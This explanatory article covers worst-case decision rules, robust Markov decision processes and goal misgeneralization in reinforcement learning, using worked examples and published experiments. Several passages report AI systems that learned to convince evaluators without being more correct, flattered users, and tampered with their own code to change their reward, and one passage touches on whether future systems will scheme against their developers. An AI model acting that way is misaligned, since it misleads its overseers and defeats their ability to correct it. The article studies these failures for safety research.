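# Pessimism about dynamics, rewards and learned goals in AI safety

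## The world, the reward and the learned goal as separate sources of error

In artificial intelligence, pessimism is a rule for acting under uncertainty. An agent that follows it considers a set of possibilities and chooses the plan whose worst result across them is best. The statistician Abraham Wald formalized such rules in the years around the Second World War. Researchers in AI safety have since adopted them because the designers of an AI system can be wrong about many things, and some of their mistakes may be harmful.

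How much the rule protects against error depends on what the set contains. A set of possible worlds covers mistakes about how the world responds to actions, and a set of possible reward functions covers mistakes about what the system should achieve. But training can also give a system a goal that nobody wrote down, which matches the designer's wishes during training and differs from them afterwards. Neither set necessarily contains a description of that goal.

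### The decision problem

Most of this research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and reward. Its standard model of a decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a horizon, which is the number of steps available. The transition function, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state after an action in a state. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. The reward function assigns a number to each state (in other versions, to each action or each step), which determines what counts as success. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an MDP without its reward function a world model. It describes the consequences of every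 action and is compatible with any goal.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state, where the interaction stops. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, normally with later rewards counting for less. This discounted sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17, so reaching it sooner gives a slightly higher return. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the dynamics and in the policy itself.

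Training never covers every situation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) treats an environment as a family of "levels", such as the possible layouts of a maze, each with its own starting state and dynamics. Distribution shift occurs when deployment draws levels from a different probability distribution than training did. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this matters because two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data and still behave differently on new data. Which setting training produces depends on the network's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it finds most readily, and on chance factors such as its random initial values.

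### Maximin and minimax regret

The worst-case rules are older than reinforcement learning, and their plainest statement comes from economics. Manski (2020), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, considers a planner who must choose an action c without knowing which state of the world s is the true one. The planner knows only that s belongs to some set, and that the result of c in s would have the value w(c, s). If the planner can put probabilities on the set, averaging is an option. Two other rules do without probabilities:

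- Maximin: choose the c that maximizes min over s of w(c, s).
- Minimax regret: choose the c that minimizes max over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)].

The bracketed term in the second rule is the regret of c in s, which is how far c falls short of the best that any action d could have achieved in s.

Maximin and minimax regret can disagree even in very small problems. Suppose a farmer must plant before knowing whether the summer will be wet or dry. Millet yields 3 either way, while rice yields 10 in a wet summer and 2 in a dry one. Maximin selects millet because its worst yield is 3, compared with 2 for rice. Minimax regret selects rice because it falls only 1 short of the best choice in a dry summer, while millet falls 7 short in a wet one. Maximin's choice depends on the dry-summer yields even though both crops do poorly then, whereas regret counts only the part of a bad result that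 a better choice would have avoided.

Manski holds that once a planner has discarded every action that another action matches or beats in every state, there is no clearly best way to choose among the rest. He also stresses that the set of states is subjective, because it lists what the planner believes could occur. Both points apply to AI, with a policy in place of the crop, expected return in place of the yield, and whatever the designer is unsure of in place of the summers. In a robust MDP the uncertainty is about the transition function, and elsewhere it may be about the reward function or the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accordingly define a policy's regret on a level as the highest expected return any policy could obtain there, minus the expected return of the policy in question.

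### Three errors

The simplest error is in the dynamics, where an agent or its designer has the wrong transition function. For example, the ice is thinner than in the model, or the motor is weaker. The agent may have the right goal but choose a plan that won't achieve it.

An agent with a wrong reward can predict the effects of its actions perfectly and still do harm. This kind of error is called reward misspecification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate it with an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass where it can. She trains a classifier to recognize terrain and defines the reward through the classifier's output. The robot later meets lava, which Alice never considered. The classifier produces a meaningless label, the reward function turns the label into an arbitrary number, and the robot may drive straight in. Rewards learned from people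 can also be wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, cite an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, attribute some reward errors to people rewarding things they want only as a means to something else.

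The learned goal can be wrong even when the reward is correct. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order, which it did not know in advance. It earned reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each incorrect one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skillfully followed that bot past every obstacle too, while its score fell. Every reward it had received in training was correct, but training had never included a bot that it would have done better to ignore.

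This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The agent pursues a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training but different behavior elsewhere. A distinguishing situation is one in which the two goals call for different behavior. Researchers have produced goal misgeneralization in several settings, most famously with a video-game agent that ran past a coin after they had moved it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, from labels that are always accurate. The system may learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the human engineer would answer. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different answers on code written to fool the engineer.

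Shah and colleagues say that a system has a goal in some setting if its behavior there can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire to reach it. The goal is implicit in the policy as a whole, and there may be no separate component in which an engineer could read or edit it. They attribute a failure in a new setting to the learned goal only if the system is capable of achieving the intended goal there, since otherwise the fault lies with its abilities.

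An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may do worse than an incompetent one. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it only got stuck. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in that environment, but the agent that followed the anti-expert got clearly negative scores. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that incompetence risks accidents, while a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

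Papers distinguish a bad reward from a badly learned goal in slightly different ways. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes bad rewards to an incorrect specification and badly learned goals to an underspecified one, which several goals fit equally well on the training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead lists underspecification as a frequent cause of bad rewards, and attributes badly learned goals to training on limited data. Much of the difference depends on what counts as the specification. The formula for a coin-collecting reward is complete wherever the coin is, but if the specification also includes a thousand training levels with the coin in the same place, it doesn't settle whether the goal is to get the coin or to reach that place. One way to tell the two errors apart is to evaluate the reward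 function in the new situation. If it gives the right value there and the policy still acts against it, the error is not in the reward.

These errors can occur together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates failures of specification from failures of generalization because their technical remedies tend to be very different, but adds that they often amplify each other. The Google DeepMind paper gives an example in which developers trained AI systems in environments that left room for minor gaming of the reward, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The systems generalized beyond this gaming and occasionally tampered with their own code to alter their reward function. Remedies for goal misgeneralization can also depend on the reward being correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose more training in situations that distinguish the intended goal from others, which assumes that the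 reward is reliable in those situations. They concede that a reward function may well be wrong in rare corner cases.

It is still hard to predict which goal a given course of training will produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem by examining agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

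### Three designs

Whether caution about a reward can influence behavior depends on the role the reward plays when the agent acts. Some agents are planners. Before acting, they use a model of the world to search through possible courses of action, score the results with an explicit reward function, and take the best. Murphy calls this decision-time planning. The robot in the lava example is a planner, and its goal is written in its reward function. If someone corrects that function or replaces it with a more cautious one, the next plan changes accordingly. A planner can have the wrong dynamics or the wrong reward, but it has little scope to have a separate goal of its own.

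Murphy describes two closely related systems that use a learned world model at different times. PlaNet plans with its model as it acts. Its successor, Dreamer, uses its model during training to generate imaginary episodes and trains a policy on them. The finished policy picks actions directly.

Many systems trained with human feedback have a policy of this kind. The policy is trained to score well on a reward model, a second network that estimates how a person would rate a candidate behavior. Because the reward model is separate from the policy, engineers can inspect it, retrain it or make it pessimistic, and changes made to it during training shape the policy. After training, the policy ordinarily acts without the reward model.

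An end-to-end policy involves no such estimate. The game-playing agents of Langosco and colleagues take in screen pixels and output moves, and their training reward came directly from the game. Like a policy trained on a reward model, they don't use a reward in deployment. They have one fewer source of error, since nobody had to estimate their reward, but goal misgeneralization can occur in both kinds of policy.

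Researchers disagree about what such a policy pursues once the rewards stop. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that a trained agent keeps trying to maximize the rewards its training leads it to expect, even if none arrive. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* denies that agents come to value reward for its own sake. It argues that in model-free policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly, reward shapes the network during training and need not become its aim. The sphere-visiting agent fits the essay better, because it could observe its past rewards but did not use them to guide its behavior. This is weak evidence about systems that can reason about their own training, which are the systems the first paper warns about. On either account, a new reward function written after training has no effect on the policy until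 someone retrains the policy with it.

### A river, a bridge and a coin

A small example can illustrate all three errors. An agent stands on one side of a river, and its designer wants it to fetch a coin worth 10 from the other side. It can cross by a bridge or take a longer detour.

| | In training | At deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | Always at the far end | On the near side, free to reach |
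| The bridge | Free, but the agent slips with probability 0.1 and then gets 0 | Closed |
| The detour | Costs 2 and never fails | Costs 2 and never fails |
| End of the episode | On reaching the coin or the far end | On reaching the coin or the far end |

The two candidate goals are the intended goal, "reach the coin", and the proxy, "reach the far end". Each assigns 10 to success. In training the coin and the far end are in the same place, but at deployment they are on opposite banks.

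An error about the dynamics would be a wrong slip probability for the bridge, such as 0.01 when the true value is 0.1. The reward would be wrong if the designer wanted the agent to get the coin but wrote a function that gives 10 for reaching the far end. In a case of goal misgeneralization, the function rewards only getting the coin and every reward in training is correct, but at deployment the agent leaves the coin on the near bank and takes the detour.

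## Planning for the worst case in how the world behaves

Engineers usually estimate transition probabilities from limited data or take them from a simplified model, so some of their numbers will be wrong. A policy that is optimal for the estimates can therefore perform poorly in the real system. One remedy is to plan for a set of transition functions at once. Operations researchers have studied this idea since the 1970s. Iyengar (2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) gave it its modern form.

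A robust MDP keeps the states, actions, reward function and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, but has an uncertainty set 𝒫 in place of the single transition function. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The robust agent still uses the expectation E to average over random outcomes whose probabilities it knows, and uses the minimum to assume the worst about probabilities it does not know. Iyengar makes this distinction in *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), an earlier report version of the work.

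We can picture the problem as a game. The agent commits to a policy, and an adversary who has seen the policy picks the transition function in 𝒫 that gives the agent the lowest return. The adversary is a device for finding this worst case, so the game doesn't assume that the world is hostile.

### The robust Bellman equation

The standard method for solving an MDP works backward from the value of later states to the value of earlier ones, through a relation called the Bellman equation. Its robust version is

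V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ over s′ of p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here V(s) is the best return the agent can guarantee from state s. The square brackets contain the immediate reward r(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ by action a, plus the discounted value of s′. The sum weights each possible next state by its probability under p, which gives the expected result of the action if p is right. The set 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution over next states that the designer considers possible after action a in state s, and the minimum picks the one with the lowest expected result. The agent then takes the action whose worst expected result is highest. If every 𝒫(s, a) contains a single distribution, this reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation.

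V appears on both sides of the equation, so the solver starts from a guess, computes the right-hand side for every state, replaces the guess with the results and repeats. Iyengar proves that each round multiplies the largest difference between two candidate solutions by at most γ, so the procedure converges to the unique solution from any starting guess.

The sets can be built from data. In one of Iyengar's constructions, the engineer counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and uses the observed frequencies as an estimate. The set contains every distribution within a certain relative entropy of that estimate, relative entropy being a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The permitted distance depends on a confidence level the engineer chooses, such as 95%, and is inversely proportional to the number of observations of that state and action,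 so the sets are smaller for well-explored parts of the environment.

Planning for the worst case takes surprisingly little extra computing. On random problems with 500 states, Iyengar's robust solver needed about as many iterations as an ordinary one and just under twice the time, though at 2,000 states it took nearly five times as long. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) reports solvers that are often slower than the ordinary method only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

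### The bridge or the detour

During training in the river example, only the bridge has uncertain dynamics. The agent loses the coin if it slips, so the bridge is worth 10(1 − q), where q is the probability of slipping. The designer estimates q at 0.1, which makes the bridge worth 9. The detour is worth 8 for certain, so an agent that trusts the estimate takes the bridge.

Suppose now that the designer only knows that q lies somewhere from 0.05 to 0.3. Leaving out discounting, the robust Bellman equation for the near bank becomes

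V = max{ min over q of 10(1 − q), 10 − 2 } = max{7, 8} = 8

The bridge is worth 7 at worst, so the robust agent takes the detour. This choice lowers its expected return by 1 if the estimate of 0.1 is right, and raises it by 1 if q is really 0.3.

The decision depends only on the upper end of the range. The two routes are equally good at q = 0.2, so a designer who could rule out anything above 0.15 would get an agent that crosses the bridge, with a guarantee of 8.5. An agent that treated every value from 0.05 to 0.3 as equally likely would also cross, because the average slip probability would be 0.175, which makes the bridge worth 8.25. Even minimax regret favors the bridge, because the bridge falls at most 1 short of the better route, while the detour can fall 1.5 short.

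Iyengar measured the same trade-off on a larger scale, in randomly generated problems where an agent must decide when to stop a changing process and collect its reward. At a confidence level of 95%, the robust policy lost about 15% of the return when the estimated probabilities were correct, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. Iyengar attributed this to the two policies differing in only a few critical states. He called these experiments preliminary, and the trade-off is not always so favorable. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, warn that a large uncertainty set can make a policy too conservative and a small one can make it insufficiently robust.

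### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for every state and action, which is valid only if the set 𝒫 has a property called rectangularity. A set is (s, a)-rectangular if it contains every combination of one distribution from each 𝒫(s, a), so the adversary's choice for one state and action does not limit its choice for any other. Under a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in that state may be linked.

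The problem is solvable because the adversary's choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in others. The search over whole transition functions therefore splits into small searches, one at each step of the recursion. With (s, a)-rectangular sets, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, but with s-rectangular sets the agent may have to randomize.

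Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all such problems efficiently. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, adapts a proof of this. In the proof, only one state gives a reward, and the adversary tries to keep the agent away from it for as long as possible. The constraints on the transitions mean that the longest possible delay would be a tour that visits every other state exactly once. Finding the worst case therefore requires determining whether such a tour exists, which is a famously hard problem about networks.

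The drawback of rectangularity is that it can admit worlds the designer knows are impossible. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its color. The chance of red is one third whatever the mixture. But a rectangular adversary can use a different mixture at each step. If it uses an urn with no blue balls for the first step, the chance that the ball isn't green is one third. If it then uses an urn with 60 blue balls for the second, the chance that a ball that isn't green is red is also one third. Multiplying the two gives red a chance of one ninth, although no urn of this kind gives red so small a chance.

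A similar thing happens over time. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions without knowing which leads to a good state worth 1 and which to a bad state worth 0. If the adversary must decide this once, at the start, the agent can choose at random the first time, see where it lands and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees a return of 4.29. If the adversary may swap the two actions before every choice, the agent learns nothing useful from experience and can do no better than keep choosing at random, which is worth 2.37. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, the adversary may even send both actions to the bad state. The guarantee then drops to 0, although the agent knows that one of the actions is good.

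Whether it is reasonable to model an adversary that chooses again at every visit depends on the application. Iyengar notes that road delays may well have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction, so a new choice at each visit is plausible, whereas a data network operates so fast that its unknown delays may stay the same over many visits. He also proves that for a policy that ignores the past, an adversary that chooses once does as much damage as one that chooses again at every visit. The freedom to change therefore matters only if the agent could have learned from a world that stayed the same.

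Other models restrain the adversary. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) limits how many times the system can depart from its estimated behavior, since everything is unlikely to go wrong at once. However, Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that the two rectangular forms are essentially the only ones that permit the simple recursion in general, unless the rewards are also restricted.

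### Adversaries and randomization in deep learning

A walking robot has too many possible positions and speeds to list in a table of states, so engineers who train neural networks approximate the worst case. Zhang and colleagues describe the dynamics by a few physical parameters, such as friction, and define the set of possible dynamics by the values those parameters can take. Some methods avoid the inner minimization, which is the search for the worst dynamics in the set. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) replaces that search with an equivalent penalty on the policy and its value.

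A more direct approach is to train a second network as the adversary. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, the adversary learns to push the robot with forces of limited strength, while the robot learns to do its task in spite of them. Training alternates between the two, so the robot practices where it is currently weakest. But according to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary may learn faster than the robot and apply disturbances so aggressive that training breaks down. The adversary is also not guaranteed to find the worst disturbance.

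Domain randomization trains a policy to do well on average across simulated conditions, though people often mention it alongside worst-case methods. Before each training episode, the simulator draws physical parameters, such as mass or friction, from ranges the engineer has chosen, with no adversary involved. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that domain randomization does not explicitly account for the worst outcomes, and contrasts it with M2TD3, an algorithm that trains against the worst dynamics in a set fixed beforehand. In the river example, with slip probabilities drawn evenly from 0.05 to 0.3, domain randomization would favor the bridge, and worst-case training would favor the detour.

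Whether training against an adversary works better than randomization is an empirical question. *Keep on Going* (2025) compared the two on humanoid robots, allowing both the same kinds and sizes of perturbation. The walking policies trained against an adversary did better, even in tests with random perturbations and in tests with no perturbations.

A much broader comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), covered 14 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones. All started from the same unperturbed tasks, but each trained by its own procedure, which for some of the robust ones included practice in deliberately perturbed simulations. The researchers then froze the policies and tested them under 220 perturbation settings in locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control, with five training runs per algorithm and 20 test episodes per condition. They scaled the scores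 so that 0 and 100 correspond to fixed reference returns in each task.

The robust algorithms did better than the others at every level of perturbation, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, and both groups' scores fell. In another test, the researchers combined several kinds of perturbation, and the two strongest robust algorithms dropped below half of their normal scores.

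These scores are limited evidence about robust MDPs, because several of the 14 algorithms target faulty sensors or misleading visual cues rather than changed dynamics, and because the scores are averages over perturbations, whereas a robust MDP's guarantee concerns the minimum. Among the algorithms that learn by interaction, a version of domain randomization did best on changed dynamics. Domain randomization optimizes average performance, so it should do well on an average score, and Chen and colleagues add that results also reflect the strength of the underlying learning algorithm. Still, the benchmark is good evidence that the methods engineers use provide some protection, and that this protection weakens as the world moves further from training conditions.

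### What the guarantee covers

Solving a robust MDP exactly guarantees that, if the true transition function belongs to 𝒫, the resulting policy's expected return under the given reward function is at least the worst-case value.

The guarantee holds only if the true transition probabilities lie in 𝒫. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, claim robustness to arbitrary changes in the transition probabilities, but only "within given sets". The river agent's guarantee of 8 assumes that the detour never fails. If a landslide has blocked it, the guarantee fails, however carefully the agent treated the bridge. When the set is estimated from data, the guarantee also holds only with some probability. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, build a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability,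 and their policy then reaches its worst-case value with at least that confidence.

The guarantee also applies only to an average over episodes, so an agent crossing a bridge with a guaranteed value of 7 can still fall in the river up to three times in ten. A neural network trained against a learned adversary has no such guarantee, because training solves neither side of the game exactly.

The members of 𝒫 differ only in what happens after an action, and the agent scores them all with the same reward function r. Grand-Clément deals mostly with uncertain transitions and known rewards. Some definitions, including that of Derman and colleagues, also allow the set to contain reward functions. With 𝒫 as defined here, the adversary can't change the rewards, and a mistake in r affects both the best case and the worst case.

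In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a drawer and separately counted how often it kept within a limit on the strain at its joints. Domain randomization matched the best method's task performance of 99.6%, yet none of its episodes stayed within the limit. The other method, SPiDR, was trained with the limit as an explicit constraint and respected it in 84% of episodes. Practice in varied physical conditions made the first policy very reliable at opening drawers but did not teach it to limit joint strain, which was not part of its training objective.

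### Knowing the failures in advance

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, raise a more basic objection. Robust MDPs assume that the agent already knows the approximate transition probabilities in every state. To know them, the agent must have explored every state, including the failures that a robust policy is supposed to avoid.

In the river example, nine crossings without a slip would be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the slip probability is below 0.3. But the designer would learn nothing from them about what happens to an agent that does slip. The example stipulates that it gets 0. A real designer would have to know whether it climbs out, breaks or floats down to a weir, and finding out directly would mean letting it fall in.

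Part of the answer is that the knowledge needn't come from the agent's own accidents, since engineers have simulators, physical theory and records of earlier failures. The set can also be made wide where data are missing. In Iyengar's construction, the permitted distance grows without limit as the number of observations goes to zero, so an untried action might lead to any state in the model, and the agent will assume that it leads to the worst one. This may paralyse the agent. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism of this kind did more harm than good.

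Even a very wide set assigns probability only to states that somebody has listed. Cohen and Hutter consider failures that nobody has thought of, in complex environments where the agent rarely sees the same state twice and the rules may change over time. They propose an agent that is pessimistic over entire world-models, which predict rewards as well as observations, and that can hand decisions to a mentor.

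## How a trained agent comes to pursue the wrong goal

A robust MDP helps an agent that has the right goal but the wrong transition probabilities, whereas in goal misgeneralization the agent has learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in 2022, using video-game agents.

### Coins, cheese and keys

CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate a new level for each episode. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end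 of the level.

When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and higher percentages helped further. Even the agent trained without randomly placed coins wasn't completely indifferent to them, since it missed them somewhat less often than it would have if they had been invisible and it could only run into them by accident.

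In the maze game, the agent is a mouse that looks for cheese. The researchers trained it with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then put the cheese in random places, and the mouse still went to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a patch at the corner during training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the patch was quite large. A little variety probably helped less here than in CoinRun because a mouse that heads for the corner loses little reward if the cheese is a few steps away, whereas an agent that runs past a coin in mid-level loses the whole reward.

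A variant of the maze removed location as a cue. The mouse was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding trials where the red line blocked the way to the gem), although nothing in training had favored color over shape. This was goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the mouse to seek lines, but not if the designer wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training rewards would have been the same in both cases.

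The keys-and-chests game rewards the agent only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that gathered every key did well. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

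An agent's own actions can also create the situation that reveals it has learned the wrong goal. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues designed, the agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around it, which made shields worth having. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include some time without monsters, fixed the problem. Even the short episodes contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, since apples earned reward and shields never did. But an agent that overvalued shields still scored well in them, so training did not correct its goal.

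### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

A low score in a new environment may only mean that the policy has broken down. To separate the two cases, Langosco and colleagues adapted a test from earlier work by Orseau and colleagues, known as "agents and devices". It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the policy did. On one explanation, the policy is an agent that optimizes some reward function R. On the other, it is a device, a rule d that optimizes nothing. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability:

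p_agt(τ) = Σ over R of p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ over d of p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the weight each reward function or rule has before anyone sees the behavior, and p(τ | d) is the chance that rule d produces τ. A popular choice is to make p(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), so trajectories with a higher return under R are exponentially more likely. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is, on average, larger than p_dev(τ) there. The same quantities indicate which goal the policy is pursuing, because the updated weight of each R is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R).

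The researchers computed these probabilities in a small grid, where the candidate goals were "reach square s" for every accessible square s. They compared four kinds of behavior:

| Behavior | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and goal as in training, and the policy reaches the goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: the goal has moved, and the policy goes to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
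| Capability failure: the start has moved, and the policy gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: the policy reaches the goal wherever the start and goal are | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns indicate a better explanation. The policy that went to the old location scored as an agent with as much certainty as the robust policy, so only its low reward distinguishes them.

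The test is hard to use outside small grids because, as Langosco and colleagues concede, the computation quickly becomes intractable and sensible prior weights over goals are hard to choose. For the video games, they offered each goal as a plausible hypothesis about the behavior they observed.

Other definitions differ slightly. Shah and colleagues also require the policy to be capable of the intended task, but they count it as capable if a better prompt or a little further training would make it do the task well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* more strictly requires the agent to be optimal for the training objective in training, and in the new conditions to be optimal for some other objective while doing very badly on the original one. This stricter definition suits proofs, but real agents, such as the key collector that also opened some chests, fit it only roughly.

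### Why training leaves the goal open

Under the strict definition, an agent comes to pursue the wrong goal because of what *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. The two objectives diverge substantially if, in some other conditions, every policy that is optimal for Ũ performs very poorly on U.

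The river example meets both conditions. In training, taking the bridge is the best policy whether the goal is the coin or the far end. At deployment, an agent that pursues the far end scores −2 under the intended goal, the penalty for the detour, when it could have scored 10.

The paper proves that if a training environment is ambiguous in this way, and the training method might return any agent that is optimal in training, the method might return one that misgeneralizes. The result holds even if the feedback contains no errors. It follows almost directly from the definitions, since an agent that pursues U in training and Ũ elsewhere is one of the agents the method might return.

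The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Langosco and colleagues draw on Amin and Singh's distinction between two reasons this may fail. The first is that some reward functions, such as one that is twice another, always lead to the same behavior, so confusing them is harmless. The second is that two reward functions lead to different behavior in some situations, but the observer has seen only situations in which they agree. Goal misgeneralization resembles the second case, with the training process in the observer's position. The reward is correct, but training covers only situations that don't distinguish the candidate reward functions.

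Ambiguity makes misgeneralization possible, but not necessarily likely. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes the common inference that because many bad solutions fit the training data, training will probably find one. The essay is about whether future AI systems will scheme against their developers, but its argument also applies to misgeneralization. It cites a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples, even though only a vanishingly small share of the functions that fit those examples get even half of the other sums right. In another experiment, researchers deliberately constructed networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These networks lay close to the one that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of the new data right.

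This is a good reason not to read the theorem as a forecast. It doesn't help the CoinRun agent, whose training did find a bad solution. What decides such cases is inductive bias, and a simple model from Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, shows how a slight initial leaning can settle the matter. Suppose that a system is a mixture of fixed policies, that policy i has weight wᵢ and earns average reward rᵢ in training, and that training can only change the weights. It does so by adjusting a score for each policy, from which the weights are computed by the standard softmax formula. Following the gradient of expected reward changes the score of policy i at the rate

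wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the current average reward of the whole mixture. Policies that earn less than the maximum fade away. If two policies both earn the maximum, the bracket is the same for both, so the one with the larger weight gains faster and its lead keeps growing. The reward never distinguished between them.

Langosco and colleagues expect the bias to favor proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because the agent achieves them more often. For example, an agent collects keys more often than it opens chests. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures that mostly care about things like food and love. For an agent to pursue a proxy in new situations, its training must also be varied enough to teach skills that work there. An agent that has only memorized a sequence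 of moves will fail without pursuing any goal.

### What earlier training leaves behind

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young studied which goal the bias selects and whether one can predict it. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one such goal and others on two in succession, with 3 million steps per goal. The main analysis covers 108 agents. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, some with a color or shape that no agent had trained on, and ran each agent for 100 episodes on each of the 276 possible pairs.

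The agents had never had to choose between two such objects in training, so their choices might have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, such that the agent's chance of preferring one object to another depended only on the difference between the two scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agents' preferences in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs, so the agents had fairly coherent preferences even in choices that training had not covered. Shape generally affected their choices more than color did, which agrees with earlier findings about this type of image-processing network.

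After the second stage of training, agents still had preferences from the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one.

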